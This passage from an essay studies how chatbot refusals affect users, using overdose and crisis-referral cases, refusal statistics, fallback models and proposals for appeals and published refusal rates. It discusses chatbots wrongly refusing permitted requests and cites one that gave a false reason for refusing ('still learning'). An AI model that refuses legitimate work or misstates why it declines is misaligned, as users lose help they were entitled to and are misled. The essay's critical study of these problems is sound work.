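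For less dangerous projects, a substitute model can keep a refusal from stopping the work completely. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam when run on its own. The pass rate was similar, 17.6%, for tasks that Fable 5's filters diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 handled alone. The diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest, but the comparison suggests that fallback lowered the pass rate by roughly the difference between the two models, which is much better for users than losing the whole task.

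### A medicine overdose at night

Suppose a woman realises at night that she has taken far more paracetamol than the packet allows. She feels well and asks a chatbot whether she can wait until morning. She should contact a poison line or the emergency services immediately, because paracetamol can damage the liver before a person feels seriously ill, and treatment works best early.

A refusal to assess the dose need not harm her if the chatbot tells her to call now and gives the right number for her country. That is what she most needs to know, and the specialist she reaches would know far more than the chatbot does. A bare refusal is much more dangerous because she may go to bed without calling, and the worst reply would be an answer that tells her to wait.

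The chatbot can't tell whether she took the tablets by accident or to harm herself, but she needs urgent help either way, so it can give her the number to call for it immediately. She doesn't need to know exactly how large a dose would be fatal in either case. The chatbot can then ask whether she is safe and whether anyone is with her. If every assistant did this, differences in how much else they were willing to say would matter much less.

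A referral can still fail if something stops the user from calling. The closest evidence concerns suicidal thoughts. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined how chatbots responded when a user turned down outside help up to ten times and then changed the subject. The chatbots urged the user to seek such help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping them in only 2.0% of those replies.

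The chatbots also differed greatly in how often they asked about the user's safety and recommended outside help, though a person in danger probably needs both. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help almost every time the user refused it, but once the user had changed the subject, it asked about their safety in only 0.7% of its replies. GPT-5.6 Luna recommended help nearly as persistently and asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies after the subject changed. The four Claude models did almost the opposite of Gemini while the user was declining help, asking about safety in nearly every reply but rarely recommending anyone else.

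A referral to a crisis line doesn't protect someone who won't call, and some people have real reasons not to. One user interviewed by Tang and colleagues avoided 988, the American crisis line, because she worried about her privacy and about police coming to her home. Another, who lived ten minutes from a hospital, later thought that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. The mental health professionals mostly favoured referrals because they thought a chatbot's own advice in a crisis was too unpredictable, and they may well be right.

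### What would help

Explaining a refusal helps people who don't know why they were refused. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave a reason or suggested an alternative. In an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, however, explanations made people more satisfied with refusals only when refusals were infrequent.

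The reason a chatbot gives for refusing also has to be true. One participant in the study by Tang and colleagues liked a chatbot that said it was "still learning how to talk about this topic", because the wording didn't make her feel at fault. But if the company has banned the topic, that explanation is false, and it encourages her to wait for an improvement instead of asking someone else. It would usually be enough for the chatbot to name the subject and the kind of rule, without details that might help someone get around the rule.

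In Zheng, Hu and colleagues' *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals produced the most negative reactions and partial answers the least negative. A company that wants satisfied customers could therefore be tempted to replace its refusals with partial answers. But users would benefit only if the reply made clear what it had left out.

Chatbots could prevent some mistaken refusals by first asking what the user means. Tang and colleagues interviewed users and professionals, and both groups wanted chatbots to do this. One question would have cleared up the misunderstanding about the man who felt tired after a drink. Asking would help less when the requested information could be used to cause harm, because an attacker can lie.

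For people who would otherwise give up, the most useful thing a refusal can add is the name of a better source. In the invented example of 1,000 people, if half of the 300 who gave up asked a professional instead, the number with sound advice would rise from 632 to 779. The suggestion has to suit the person. One professional proposed offering both a crisis phone line and a text service, and asking which the person would be more likely to use. A security analyst might need a link to a verification programme. Companies are less likely to recommend a rival's assistant, even when that would be the quickest solution.

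Published refusal rates would show how common wrong refusals are and help people choose an assistant. Anthropic announced that biology fallbacks had fallen by 85% but didn't give the starting rate, so a biologist couldn't tell how often Fable 5 would still decline. Useful figures would cover each subject separately, include apps as well as APIs, and show the share of dangerous requests that the assistant answers. Independent testers should choose the questions, and they could judge the refusals against written criteria, such as those that Linder and colleagues propose for security requests.

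Published refusal rates could also help attackers find the most permissive assistant, although public tests already do. None of these measures would stop an attacker from switching to another assistant, a problem that would need to be addressed by minimum rules for every company.

An appeals process would let users ask a human reviewer to reconsider a refusal. It would be too slow for someone who has taken too much paracetamol, but it could allow a blocked research project to continue, and each successful appeal would give the company an example of a mistake to correct. The cost need not be prohibitive. If a company had a billion users, one in 10,000 appealed each week, and each case took five minutes, it would need about 210 full-time reviewers. Some attackers would appeal too, so reviewers would need authority to ask for evidence and reject appeals. For automated projects, the software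 should pause after a refusal and alert the person in charge, who could then appeal or do that step another way.
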